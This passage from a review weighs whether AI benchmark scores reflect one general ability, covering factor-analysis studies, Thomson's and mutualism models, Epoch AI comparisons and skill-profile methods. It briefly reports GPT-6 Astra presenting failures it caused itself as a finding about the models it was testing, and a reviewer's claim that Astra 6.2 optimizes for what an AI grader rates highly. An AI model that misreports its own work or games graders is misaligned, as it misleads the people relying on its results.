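yⱼ = λⱼ₁f₁ + λⱼ₂f₂ + … + εⱼ

where n is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and wₖ expresses how strongly size affects capability k. The term δₖ lets two models of the same size differ in capability, and εⱼ absorbs measurement error and whatever is peculiar to one test. Before fitting, Kearns transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped relation between size and accuracy. This model did better than ordinary factor analysis on measures of fit that penalise complexity. It also removed a dominant factor that, according to Kearns, appears to stand in for size.

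| Study | Models | Tests | Basis for the structure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three correlated factors, 82% of variance together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then fit | General factor with 66%, plus one weaker factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor with 75% |
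| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | Eight uncorrelated factors |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6, by question | Fit, prediction and simplicity | General factor plus one per benchmark |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Comparison of models with and without size | No dominant factor once size is included |

The percentages in the table are not directly comparable because the 66% is for one factor in a two-factor model, the 75% is for the only factor, and the 82% is for three factors together. Studies that use principal components report even higher figures, as expected from that method. Kearns describes an analysis by Ruan and colleagues (2024) of 77 models on seven benchmarks, in which the first component explained about 80% of the variance and the first three together explained 96.7%. Krakauer (2026) found that the first component explained 90% of the variance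 on five benchmarks.

### Ages and sizes of the models

A factor's share of the variance depends on how much the models in the sample differ. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8 across models of widely varying age and size, so that 80% of each test's variance is shared and 20% is specific to that test. Among models of similar age and size, the shared variance might be only a quarter as large, while the specific variance stays the same. The correlation would then be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2), or 0.5, and the general factor would look much weaker even though nothing about how the models work had changed.

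The samples cover wide ranges of model size. The models Burnell and colleagues studied ran from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters, and the logarithm of size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension and at about 0.5 with each of the other two factors. Hardy and colleagues estimated the effect of size after controlling for training method and submitter. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 on the general factor's scale and 0.52 on the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It had little effect on the other five benchmark factors, with estimates between −0.08 and 0.13.

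Size contributes heavily to the general factor but may not explain all of it. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the rank correlation between parameter count and the general factor was 0.62. Two tests with the average general loading of 0.81 would correlate at 0.66 because of that factor. If size affects the tests only through the general factor, they would still correlate at about 0.54 among models of equal size. By comparison, tests of human ability correlate at 0.45 to 0.50 on average.

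That calculation is hard to reconcile with Kearns's view of the dominant factor, possibly because parameter count is only a rough measure of scale. Two models with the same number of parameters may have learned from very different amounts of text, and part of what remains at equal size could reflect that difference. But Kearns's result shows only that a statistical model that includes size can describe the scores without a dominant factor, not that the factor contained only size.

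The evidence on age is weaker. In Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% to 64% between periods, but the last period contains only four models, too few to establish a fall. Random scores for four models on four unrelated tests would typically give the first component a share of about 60%, because so few points always lie close to some line.

To test whether a model's age matters, Maimon and colleagues fitted their factors to 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the task scores of 12 newer ones. The average squared error was 0.10 for the earlier models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones. The researchers concluded that newer models mostly vary along the existing factors and add no new ones. The three- to fourfold increase in error gives that conclusion only modest support, though some increase is normal on data not used to fit the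 factors.

### Near-duplicate models

Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are variants of a few base models. People train a base model a little further, merge it with another or compress it, and submit the result under a new name. If every model appeared ten times, the correlations would be the same, so duplication alone cannot create a general factor. But it gives popular families extra weight. It also makes a sample look larger than it is, which lowers the thresholds in parallel analysis and lets minor factors pass more easily.

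Ilić and Gignac made the most direct check of whether the general factor came mainly from copies of the same models. They started with 3,862 entries, used a clustering method to remove near-identical ones, and dropped those that had since disappeared from the site, which left 2,415. Keeping only models judged distinct, based largely on name and size, reduced the number to 1,599. A stricter rule, which treated two models of equal size as duplicates if 20 or fewer single-character edits would turn one name into the other, left 591. All three samples gave very similar results. The check can miss some copies, since two people can train the same base model and choose completely different names, but a general factor that came mainly from copies should have weakened when three quarters of the 2,415 models were removed.

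Hardy and colleagues attributed about 9% of the variation in scores to who submitted the model, compared with 4% to the model's architecture. They corrected for the submitter when estimating the effects of size and training, but not when comparing the six structures. The size of the benchmark-specific factors could therefore partly reflect which model families people like to modify.

Related models distort results most in small samples, as with the two davinci models. Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of their 60 models, repeated this five times, and found that the factors rotated by less than 14 degrees. This shows that no small set of models determined the whole solution. The procedure is a weaker test of family effects, because random removal usually leaves some members of each large family in the sample.

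### The choice of tests

A factor analysis cannot find a skill that none of the tests requires. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because four of their tasks measured language modelling, three of them by how well a model predicts ordinary text. Ilić and Gignac's tests included no such task, and neither did the ten benchmarks behind the single factor. One of the three factors in the early result could therefore disappear without any change in the models.

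Similar tests can also inflate a general factor. Nine of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used came from a single source, MMLU, and their three composites for domain knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this narrow range may have inflated the general factor. They also dropped some questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of the test they belonged to, which makes each test more consistent. Test length also matters, because longer tests contain less random error. The average correlation was 0.73 across all 12 tests and 0.63 among the six with 52 or fewer questions, which is still high by human standards.

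Results on tests that use pictures are harder to explain with a general factor. Besides analysing existing benchmarks, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* gave ten models a set of new tests. One was a version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing one. Accuracy on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. GPT-5 solved 28% of these puzzles, while Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, solved 49%.

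With only ten models, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Three of the ten also scored close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, and the test cannot rank models that are guessing. But the average over all the new tests correlated at 0.86 with the standard benchmarks. The result does show that a factor accounting for 75% of the variance on ten benchmarks need not account for a similar share on tests of another kind.

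The effect of adding a test also depends on which models are in the sample. Hardy and colleagues found that models with a chat template or instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, scored 1.82 higher on the factor specific to the instruction-following benchmark. They also scored 1.03 lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, though this effect was less reliable. Yet in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*, an instruction-following benchmark loads 0.86 on the single factor. This may be because nearly all the models in that sample had instruction tuning, whereas the leaderboard mixes models with and without it. A skill shows up as a separate factor only if the models in the sample differ in it independently of their other skills.

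### The rule for keeping factors

The rule for keeping factors could alone explain much of the difference between one factor and eight. With 44 tasks, Kaiser's rule keeps a factor that explains as little as 1/44, or 2.3%, of the variance. In random tables of the same size, the eighth-largest eigenvalue is typically close to 2, so parallel analysis would require the eighth factor to explain about twice as much variance. Some of the eight might still pass, but the weaker ones are doubtful.

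Maimon and colleagues also tested other numbers of factors. With six or seven, some skills merged or vanished, and the solution rotated by 43 to 60 degrees from the original. With nine or ten, the original eight factors rotated by at most 26 degrees, and the additional ones looked redundant. Leaving out any one task had almost no effect. The eight-factor solution is therefore fairly stable for these 60 models and 44 tasks. This does not show that the small factors would reappear in a different dataset, however, and the weaker reconstruction of newer models is a reason for caution.

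Parallel analysis can also keep too few factors. For 156 models and ten tests, its usual form keeps a second factor only if the second eigenvalue exceeds about 1.3. The loadings in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* imply a first eigenvalue of about 7.7, which leaves about 2.3 for the other nine together, so a second factor would need more than half of the remainder. A separate skill shared by two or three of the ten benchmarks could easily fall short of that. This problem arose in Ilić and Gignac's study, where parallel analysis indicated one factor but a one-factor model did not fit the data.

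A structure can fit the data well even if its factors don't correspond to distinct skills. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions so that each "benchmark" became a random mixture, the flexible structures still fitted well. Their additional factors can evidently absorb leftover correlation whether or not it reflects the skill a benchmark is named for. Predicting held-back answers is a better test because fitting chance patterns in the original data does not improve those predictions. On this test, adding the benchmark factors to the general factor improved the results.

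### Findings that survive the checks

The best-supported finding is that language models that do well on one text-based test tend to do well on others, and that a single factor captures much of this tendency. The pattern held when Ilić and Gignac removed most of the near-duplicates, and their data suggest that a good part of it would remain among models of equal size. Different rules for deciding how many factors to keep give different numbers, but they all keep a strong first factor. The studies use different tests, yet in each study most correlations between tests are positive. The finding can't safely be extended to tests with pictures, where the evidence is sparse and conflicting.

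One dimension is also probably not enough. Ilić and Gignac needed a second factor in all three of their samples, even though parallel analysis had favoured a single factor. Hardy and colleagues predicted answers better with benchmark factors than without them, and their factor for following instructions hardly changed with model size, so differences in size cannot explain it. The skills found beyond the general dimension vary with the tests and the sample. They were knowledge and reading in one study and instruction following in another, and no particular list of additional skills has been replicated when both the tests and the sample changed.

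The studies do not establish an exact number of factors or the exact percentage of variance that the general factor explains. This matters when people use a general factor to compare individual models. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard's models by their general factor, and the new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the official one. But only one of the models in the official top 1% remained in the top 1%.

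## Whether a general factor shows a single ability

The argument from correlated test scores to the view that competence is one quantity runs as follows:

1. Scores on different tests correlate positively across systems.
2. A single factor summarises much of the correlation.
3. The best explanation of that factor is a single ability, which every system has to some degree and uses on every test.
4. So a system's competence is, to a good approximation, one quantity.

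The factor studies support the first two premises, at least for tests in text. The third premise is about what causes the scores, which a table of scores does not show. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses two terms from the study of human intelligence to distinguish the statistical pattern from its possible cause. Psychometric g is a statistical regularity, the first principal component of a set of test scores. Psychological g is a capacity that makes the scores correlate. Someone can accept psychometric g and deny psychological g if something else could have produced the correlations.

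### Thomson's alternative

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that test scores could be explained without Spearman's general factor. Thomson supposed that the mind has a great many small components, called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them.

Suppose every system has 100 elementary skills, whose levels vary across systems independently of one another, each with variance 1. Each test needs 80 of these skills, chosen at random, and a system's score is the sum of its levels in those 80. Two tests then share 80 × 0.8, or 64, skills on average. Only the shared skills make the scores vary together, so the covariance is 64, while each score has a variance of 80. The correlation is therefore 64/80, or 0.8. For three such tests, the first principal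 component accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.8)/3, or 87%, of the variance, as it did for three tests with one common factor. Yet this model contains no general ability, because a system's level in one skill does not predict its level in another.

Which skills each test happens to draw makes little difference, because any two sets of 80 skills out of 100 must share at least 60, so no pair of tests can correlate below 0.75. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a set of research notes, points out that when there are many skills, the result is much the same if each skill enters a test independently with a fixed probability, rather than every test needing exactly 80.

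Thomson's model also reproduces the more exact pattern on which Spearman relied. If test i needs a fraction pᵢ of the N skills and test j a fraction pⱼ, they share pᵢpⱼN skills on average, and

rᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ

This is Spearman's rule rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ, with each loading λ equal to √p. A test then has a high loading because it needs many skills. GPQA Diamond, which had a loading of 0.94 in the study that found a single factor, would need about 88% of the elementary skills, and Humanity's Last Exam, with a loading of 0.77, would need about 59%. *Measuring mental capacity* compares Thomson's model with Spearman's and finds them statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about how the brain works.

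Krakauer reports that when psychologists built separate sets of tests for people, the general factors from those sets correlated above 0.95. Spearman's single ability would explain this, but so would Thomson's model. If there are two sets of ten tests, and each test needs 80 of the 100 skills, chosen at random, the total scores on the two sets correlate at 0.98, because each total comes close to counting all 100 skills equally.

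The two accounts differ a good deal in how well a general factor predicts any particular skill. In Thomson's model, the factor amounts to the sum of all 100 skills. That sum accounts for 80% of the variance in each test's scores (a correlation of 0.89) but only 1% of the variance in each skill (a correlation of 0.1). A mouse with an excellent general score could easily be bad at recognising cheese, if that were one of the 100 skills.

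Under this model, two tests that correlate at 0.73, the average in Ilić and Gignac's sample, must each need about 73% of all the skills there are. That is a large share, but it is not absurd for tests in text, since nearly all of them require a system to follow instructions, keep track of a passage and give its answer in the right form. But if a few such skills account for most of the differences between systems, a defender of the single ability could group them and call the group general competence. The remaining disagreement would be about whether a system can have some of these skills without the others, and correlations between scores cannot settle that.

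### Abilities that strengthen one another

In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, a model in which skills affect each other, unlike in Thomson's model. *The Wiring of Intelligence* lists mutualism among the rival explanations of why human test scores correlate. In this model, each ability grows towards its own limit, and progress in other abilities helps it grow. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary learns more from reading, and reading enlarges the vocabulary.

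A stripped-down version with two abilities shows how the correlation arises. Let K₁ and K₂ be the levels that the abilities would reach alone, and let M be the strength of the help that each gives the other. The final levels are

x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂

x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁

If K₁ and K₂ are independent across systems and equally variable, the final levels of the two abilities correlate at 2M/(1 + M²). With M = 0.5, the correlation is 0.8, even though K₁ and K₂ are uncorrelated.

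Mutualism is closer to the single-ability view than Thomson's model is, because improving one ability also improves the other. With M = 0.5, raising K₁ by 1 raises x₁ by 1.33 and x₂ by 0.67. But the benefit spreads only through learning. In a trained network whose weights no longer change, one ability could fail in a new environment without affecting the other.

### Spending, shared data and benchmarks as targets

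Scores also correlate across AI systems for reasons that don't apply to schoolchildren. Krakauer notes that developers design each model to improve on its predecessors, so early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models of the same generation, but developers raise both from one generation to the next. If the standard deviation of the generation averages is twice that of scores within a generation, the correlation across the whole sample is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

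Krakauer adds two more causes. Developers train models on overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that has learned from more of the same mixture will tend to know more about law, chemistry and programming alike. Developers also know the benchmarks and work to improve on them, and a company that wants to announce the best score on nineteen tests has a reason to work on all nineteen.

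Epoch AI, the research group that produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives a similar warning about its own data, in which the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

None of this rules out a single ability. More computing power and data might improve scores everywhere by raising one underlying ability or by raising many separate skills at once, and the scores would look much the same either way.

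### Epoch AI's deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and improving each one takes completely unrelated work. Scores still rise together in that world because customers want all of the abilities, so developers work on all of them.

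Epoch AI examined whether one factor or several explain the scores behind its index, which combines 39 benchmarks. It kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, estimated missing scores from the most similar cases, and ran a principal component analysis. The first component explained about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond down to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. In a parallel analysis, this component explained far more variance than would be expected from random data. The second component was borderline significant, and the rest were consistent with noise.

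The second component gave positive weights to tests of agents that operate computers, do office work or run a simulated factory. It gave negative weights to two tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. When the analysis's author showed it to a colleague, the colleague replied, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on the component all came from Anthropic's Claude series, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. (A high score here means a leaning towards agent work relative to a model's general level, not better agent work than GPT-5's.)

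Epoch AI counts this as a little evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents without a similar investment in advanced mathematics, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. A borderline component in a table with many gaps is weak evidence by itself, but a similar contrast appeared later. Lee split Epoch AI's index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scored 164, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167, although Astra was two points ahead on the overall index.

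### The case for a single ability

The best evidence for the deep world comes from the first language models trained at scale. Developers trained them only to predict the next piece of a text, using web pages that nobody had selected with much care, yet the models beat specialised systems at one language task after another. The developers had not worked on each task separately, so such work cannot explain the gains. Epoch AI contrasts this with AlphaGo, which played the board game go better than any human but could do nothing else. Today's general-purpose models descend from the early language models.

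The correlations between benchmarks also fit the view that developers do not have to build each ability separately. If they did, we would expect tests of the same kind to agree much better than tests of different kinds. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found median correlations of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. The difference is small, but a general rise in scores over time would shrink it even if each ability had to be built separately.

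Specialisation also looks modest next to overall progress. GPT-6 Astra's scores in mathematics and software engineering are six index points apart, while its overall score of 166 is 36 points above that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Someone who knew only a model's general level would have predicted its standing in either subject quite well.

A language model uses the same weights to answer questions in law and in chemistry, so training that changes them can affect both. Krakauer says that if the correlations come from the shared architecture and the shared objective of predicting text, they are closer to a real mechanism than to a statistical summary. But a shared mechanism need not be a single ability, because one network can store many skills, and training can change some of them much more than others.

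General pretraining shows that much competence transfers between tasks, but not that all of it does, or that transfer works as well in later stages of training, when developers use specialised data. Epoch AI points out that developers now spend heavily on practice environments for particular industries, which would be odd if any training improved everything. But this spending is compatible with the deep world if skills learned in one industry help in others.

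### Two models with the same index and different work

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index with roughly equal scores, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

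In an earlier round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded each piece of work against a list of things an employee's work would have to get right, so 65% means that the model met 65% of the items. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that this round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, and then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

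The previous versions of the two leading models had tied in that round, at 65% each. If the tasks and grading stayed comparable, Anthropic's model gained 17 points from one version to the next and OpenAI's gained none, but the two remained roughly level on the index. That is hard to explain if a single ability determines performance on every task.

Such a gap is still possible under a single general factor, because the factor always leaves part of each score unexplained. Suppose that it accounts for 80% of the variance in work scores, and that those scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across models. The difference in work scores between two models with identical general ability would then have a standard deviation of 20 × √(0.2 + 0.2), or about 13 points. Nearly one such pair in five would differ by at least 17 points. The gap therefore shows that equal index scores do not guarantee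 equal work scores, but one gap of this size is not very surprising even if a single factor dominates.

The result also depends on whose work one tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, though a company announcing a product picks results that flatter it. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), an outside comparison on 206 tasks in 11 fields, also ranks Astra above Fable. Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, a weakness that matches Epoch AI's second component and Lee's breakdown by subject. The same contrast recurs across different tests and several generations of models, which is better evidence for separable skills than the 17 points are.

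The gap may also have little to do with what GPT-6.2 Astra can do. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants, and that optimizes for whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's judgement, based partly on other users' impressions. If it is right, some of the missing 17 points reflect what the model optimizes for rather than a missing skill, and a score on a work task cannot distinguish between the two.

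### Training one skill and measuring the rest

The explanations predict different results when a developer deliberately changes a system. In Thomson's example, test A leaves out 20 of the 100 skills, and tests B, C and D each need about 16 of those 20. If a developer trains only those 20 skills and raises each by one standard deviation, scores on B, C and D rise by 16/√80, or about 1.8 standard deviations, but scores on A do not change.

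| Explanation of the correlations | Tests B, C and D | Test A |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Rise together | Rises with them, in proportion to its loading |
| Thomson's sampled skills | Rise by about 1.8 standard deviations | Stays the same |
| Mutualism | Rise | Rises by less, and only if learning continues |
| Separate work on each skill | Rise if they need the trained skills | Stays the same |

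Several tests on the left are needed because even someone who believes in one ability accepts that a model can learn the tricks of a single test. The training also has to be narrow. If the developer picked the 20 skills at random from the 100, test A would also need about 16 of them, and scores on all four tests would rise by 1.8. Broad training makes 100 separate skills look like one ability, so the steady gains from larger models and more data cannot show which of the two a model has.

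This experiment would have the same result under Thomson's model and in the contingent world, so telling them apart requires comparing AI systems of the same age, with the same budget and similar training data. Thomson's model predicts that scores will still correlate strongly among these systems, because the tests still share skills. In the contingent world, the correlations come only from developers improving everything at once, so they should nearly vanish.

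In a clean version of the training experiment, researchers would train one copy of a base model on a narrow skill and give a second copy, the control, the same amount of additional training on ordinary text. They would then test both copies on questions written after the training data were collected, since older tests may appear in that data. The control matters because further training of any kind can teach a model to answer in the expected format, which would raise many scores without improving any other skill.

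Epoch AI suggests an easier check, which is finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and seeing whether scores on it still follow the general component. But outsiders do not know what the models were trained on, so they cannot tell what is unusual for those models. New benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which biases the choice of benchmark.

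Robot control might be such a case. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, a *Hindustan Times* report, gives results on RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, and it beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic says the improvement extends to robot tasks it never explicitly trained the model on. A single ability would produce this kind of transfer. But Anthropic also reports better vision, coding and reasoning in the new version, and robot control plausibly needs all three. The gain could have come from one general ability or from several skills that improved in the same release. Only testing a copy of Fable 5.1 with just one of those improvements could show which explanation is right.

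## Competence as a profile of skills in one system

Factor analysis needs scores from many systems. The ADeLe Team, a research group that builds tests for language models, points out that it also misses any skill that nearly all or nearly none of those systems have. Finding out whether one particular system has a skill, such as whether a certain mouse can recognise cheese, requires a method that works from that system's own successes and failures.

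Such a method produces a skill profile, a list of separate skill levels for one system. Researchers give the system tasks that demand different amounts of each skill and see which demands it fails to meet. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that has to fetch a reward from behind one of three walls. The agent must understand that the reward still exists when out of sight (object permanence), remember which wall it is behind, and find a way there. If the agent fails, it may lack any of the three skills, but if it does well on other tasks that need memory and navigation, it probably lacks object permanence.

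A small calculation shows how much the other tasks help to identify a missing skill. Suppose an agent succeeds only if it has object permanence, memory and navigation, and that it is as likely to have each skill as to lack it, independently of the others. A failure rules out only the combination in which the agent has all three. Object permanence is missing in four of the other seven, so the probability that the agent lacks it is only 57%. If results on other tasks establish that the agent has memory and navigation, the probability rises to 100%. If an agent with all three skills would still fail by accident one time in ten, the probability is instead 91% after one failure and 99% after two.

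### Skills that multiply

Inferring a skill profile from a score requires knowing how the skills combine, and even then different profiles can produce the same score. Suppose a mouse steers correctly on 90% of attempts and recognises cheese on 90%, and the errors are unrelated. On a task that needs both skills, it succeeds 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the time. A second mouse that steers perfectly but recognises cheese on only 81% of attempts has the same success rate. Their average skill levels are also close, at 0.9 and 0.905.

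Both mice score 81% on the original task, but that score doesn't predict how well each will do when the task changes. If they have to pick out two pieces of cheese in a row, the first mouse succeeds 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and the second 66% (1.0 × 0.81 × 0.81). If they only have to run down a winding corridor, the first succeeds 90% of the time and the second always succeeds.

Skills are non-compensatory when a task needs all of them, so strength in one cannot make up for lack of another. Multidimensional item response theory usually adds skill levels together, which suits tasks where one skill can substitute for another, such as finding cheese by sight or by smell.

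### Measurement layouts

Burden and colleagues' method, called a measurement layout, is a directed network that links the features of a task and the profile of a system to a probability of success. They first applied it to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which contestants' agents, most of them trained by reinforcement learning, had to find a reward in a three-dimensional arena. They selected 69 simple tasks and 68 agents, and knew nothing about how the agents worked.

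| Part of the layout | In the Animal-AI study |
|---|---|
| Task demands | The reward's size, its distance, and whether it lies to the left, to the right or behind |
| Capability levels | Navigation, from 0 to 5.3, and vision, from 0 to 1.9 |
| Bias | A preference for going left or right |
| Noise | Variation that nothing else in the layout explains |
| Linking functions | The formulas that turn all this into a chance of success |

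The linking functions first compare each capability with the demand on it. Leaving out scaling constants, and with σ as the same S-shaped curve that item response theory uses, they are

navigation performance = σ(navigation ability − distance − penalty if the reward is behind + bias × side)

visual performance = σ(visual ability − smallness of the reward)

Side is negative for rewards on the left and positive for rewards on the right, and the bias is negative or positive depending on which side the agent prefers. Their product is therefore positive when the reward is on the agent's preferred side, and this raises the agent's chance of reaching it. The layout then multiplies the two performances, since navigation doesn't help an agent that can't see the reward, and adjusts the result for noise.

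For example, suppose an agent has navigation 2.5 and vision 0.9, with no bias and no noise, and a reward lies straight ahead at distance 1.5 with smallness 0.4. Its navigation performance is σ(1.0), or 0.73, and its visual performance is σ(0.5), or 0.62, so it succeeds 46% of the time. At distance 3.5, navigation performance drops to 0.27 and success to 17%. Better vision could raise the success rate to 27% at most.

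This calculation predicts a result from a known profile. Burden and colleagues use Bayes' rule to run it in reverse and estimate an unknown profile from the agent's results. They start with no strong assumption about the agent's levels, calculate how probable its actual results would be under different profiles, and give more weight to the profiles that make those results likely. Because they can't check every possible profile, an algorithm samples 2,000 plausible ones. The sample's mean is the estimate, and its spread shows the uncertainty. Failures on large but distant rewards mostly lower the estimate for navigation, and failures on near but tiny ones mostly lower the estimate for vision, so neither skill needs its own set of tests.

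### What the 68 agents could do

Navigation and vision abilities correlated across the agents. The weakest agent succeeded on 4% of tasks and had both abilities near zero, while the strongest succeeded on 99% and had both near the maximum. However, some agents in the middle were clearly better at one than the other. Some also had a strong bias towards one side, measuring 1.14 in one agent and 0.78 in the opposite direction in another.

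The agent Juohmaru had a 54% success rate, a navigation level of 2.50 and a visual level of 0.92, with each level a little under half of its scale. Sparklemotion had a 36% success rate, a navigation level of 0.40 and a visual level of 0.59, which are 8% and 31% of their scales. These estimates are rough. Juohmaru's navigation level, for example, has a standard deviation of 1.08, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.7 on a scale that ends at 5.3. With only 69 results per agent, the method can't find small imbalances.

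Burden and colleagues also tested whether the profiles could predict results. They held back a fifth of the tasks, inferred each profile from the rest, and repeated this 15 times. For agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, predictions from the profile had a smaller squared error than predictions from the agent's overall success rate. Agents that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail have little variation in their results to predict.

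In this layout, distance counts only toward the difficulty of navigation, although a distant reward also looks smaller. An agent that fails to see faraway rewards would therefore get a low navigation score, even if it could walk to them.

### Thirty agents with known profiles

Nobody knew the true abilities of the competition agents, so Burden and colleagues ran a second study using agents with known abilities. One team invented 30 agents with specified profiles and simulated their results on tests of object permanence. The other team built a layout and tried to recover the profiles without having seen them.

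The new layout had seven capabilities, since the agents also had to deal with ramps, platforms and lava. The demand on object permanence was the number of possible hiding places multiplied by the time the reward spent out of sight. Team B subtracted this demand from the agent's object permanence level and put the difference through the S-shaped curve. They then multiplied the result by memory performance, because an agent that forgets where the reward went cannot use its knowledge that the reward still exists. Object permanence had no effect on tasks where nothing was hidden.

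Team B described about three quarters of the agents correctly. It did especially well with agents that had object permanence but failed because of one specific weakness, such as poor handling of lava. The table below shows the typical errors, with each ability scored from 0 to 1. The last column covers the 13 agents that Team A built using only features that were in the layout.

| Skill | Error, all 30 agents | Error, 13 agents |
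|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Navigation on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |

For comparison, guessing 0.5 for every agent would give an error of 0.29 if the true levels were spread evenly, and 0.5 if every level were either 0 or 1. An error of 0.28 for object permanence, the skill the tests targeted, is therefore unimpressive, while 0.13 is good. The improvement did not extend to vision or memory.

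Team A built one agent to show object permanence in tasks with cups but to pass only 10% of the others. The layout did not include the type of task, so Team B concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. This mistake was reasonable, because the cup tasks were the only object-permanence tasks without platforms.

Team B also missed the "fraudsters", agents that imitated object permanence with a simpler rule, such as going to where the reward was last visible. They resemble the mouse that reaches cheese by going to the corner. A layout for that mouse could include a bias towards the upper right, but only if someone had thought of that bias.

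### Demand scales for language models

Building a layout takes an expert who knows the tasks in detail. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, automated much of this work for language models. They wrote 18 rubrics, each used to rate one kind of demand a question makes, from 0 for none to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes.

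In the Sally-Anne test, for example, the test-taker has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, although Anne has since moved it. The test might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The language model GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people settled on ratings for a sample of these questions, and GPT-4o's agreement with those ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

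To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot the model's success rate against the level of demand, fit a falling S-shaped curve, and take the level at which the model succeeds half the time as its ability. For Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, this gives 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences. The model's accuracy on the 3,785 questions behind that figure was 62%. Copying each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

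The scale also stays the same when new models appear, because the rubric sets each question's difficulty, whereas in item response theory difficulty depends on which other systems got the question right. One weakness of the rubric method is that a question's other demands may be as high as the one being measured. A level-4 chemistry question may also need level-4 logic, so poor logic can lower a model's apparent knowledge of chemistry.

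The 15 models Zhou and colleagues tested had profiles of different shapes. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Training to reason step by step raised logical and quantitative reasoning, and also the modelling of other minds, even in fairly small models. (The last of these results rests on only about 300 questions.)

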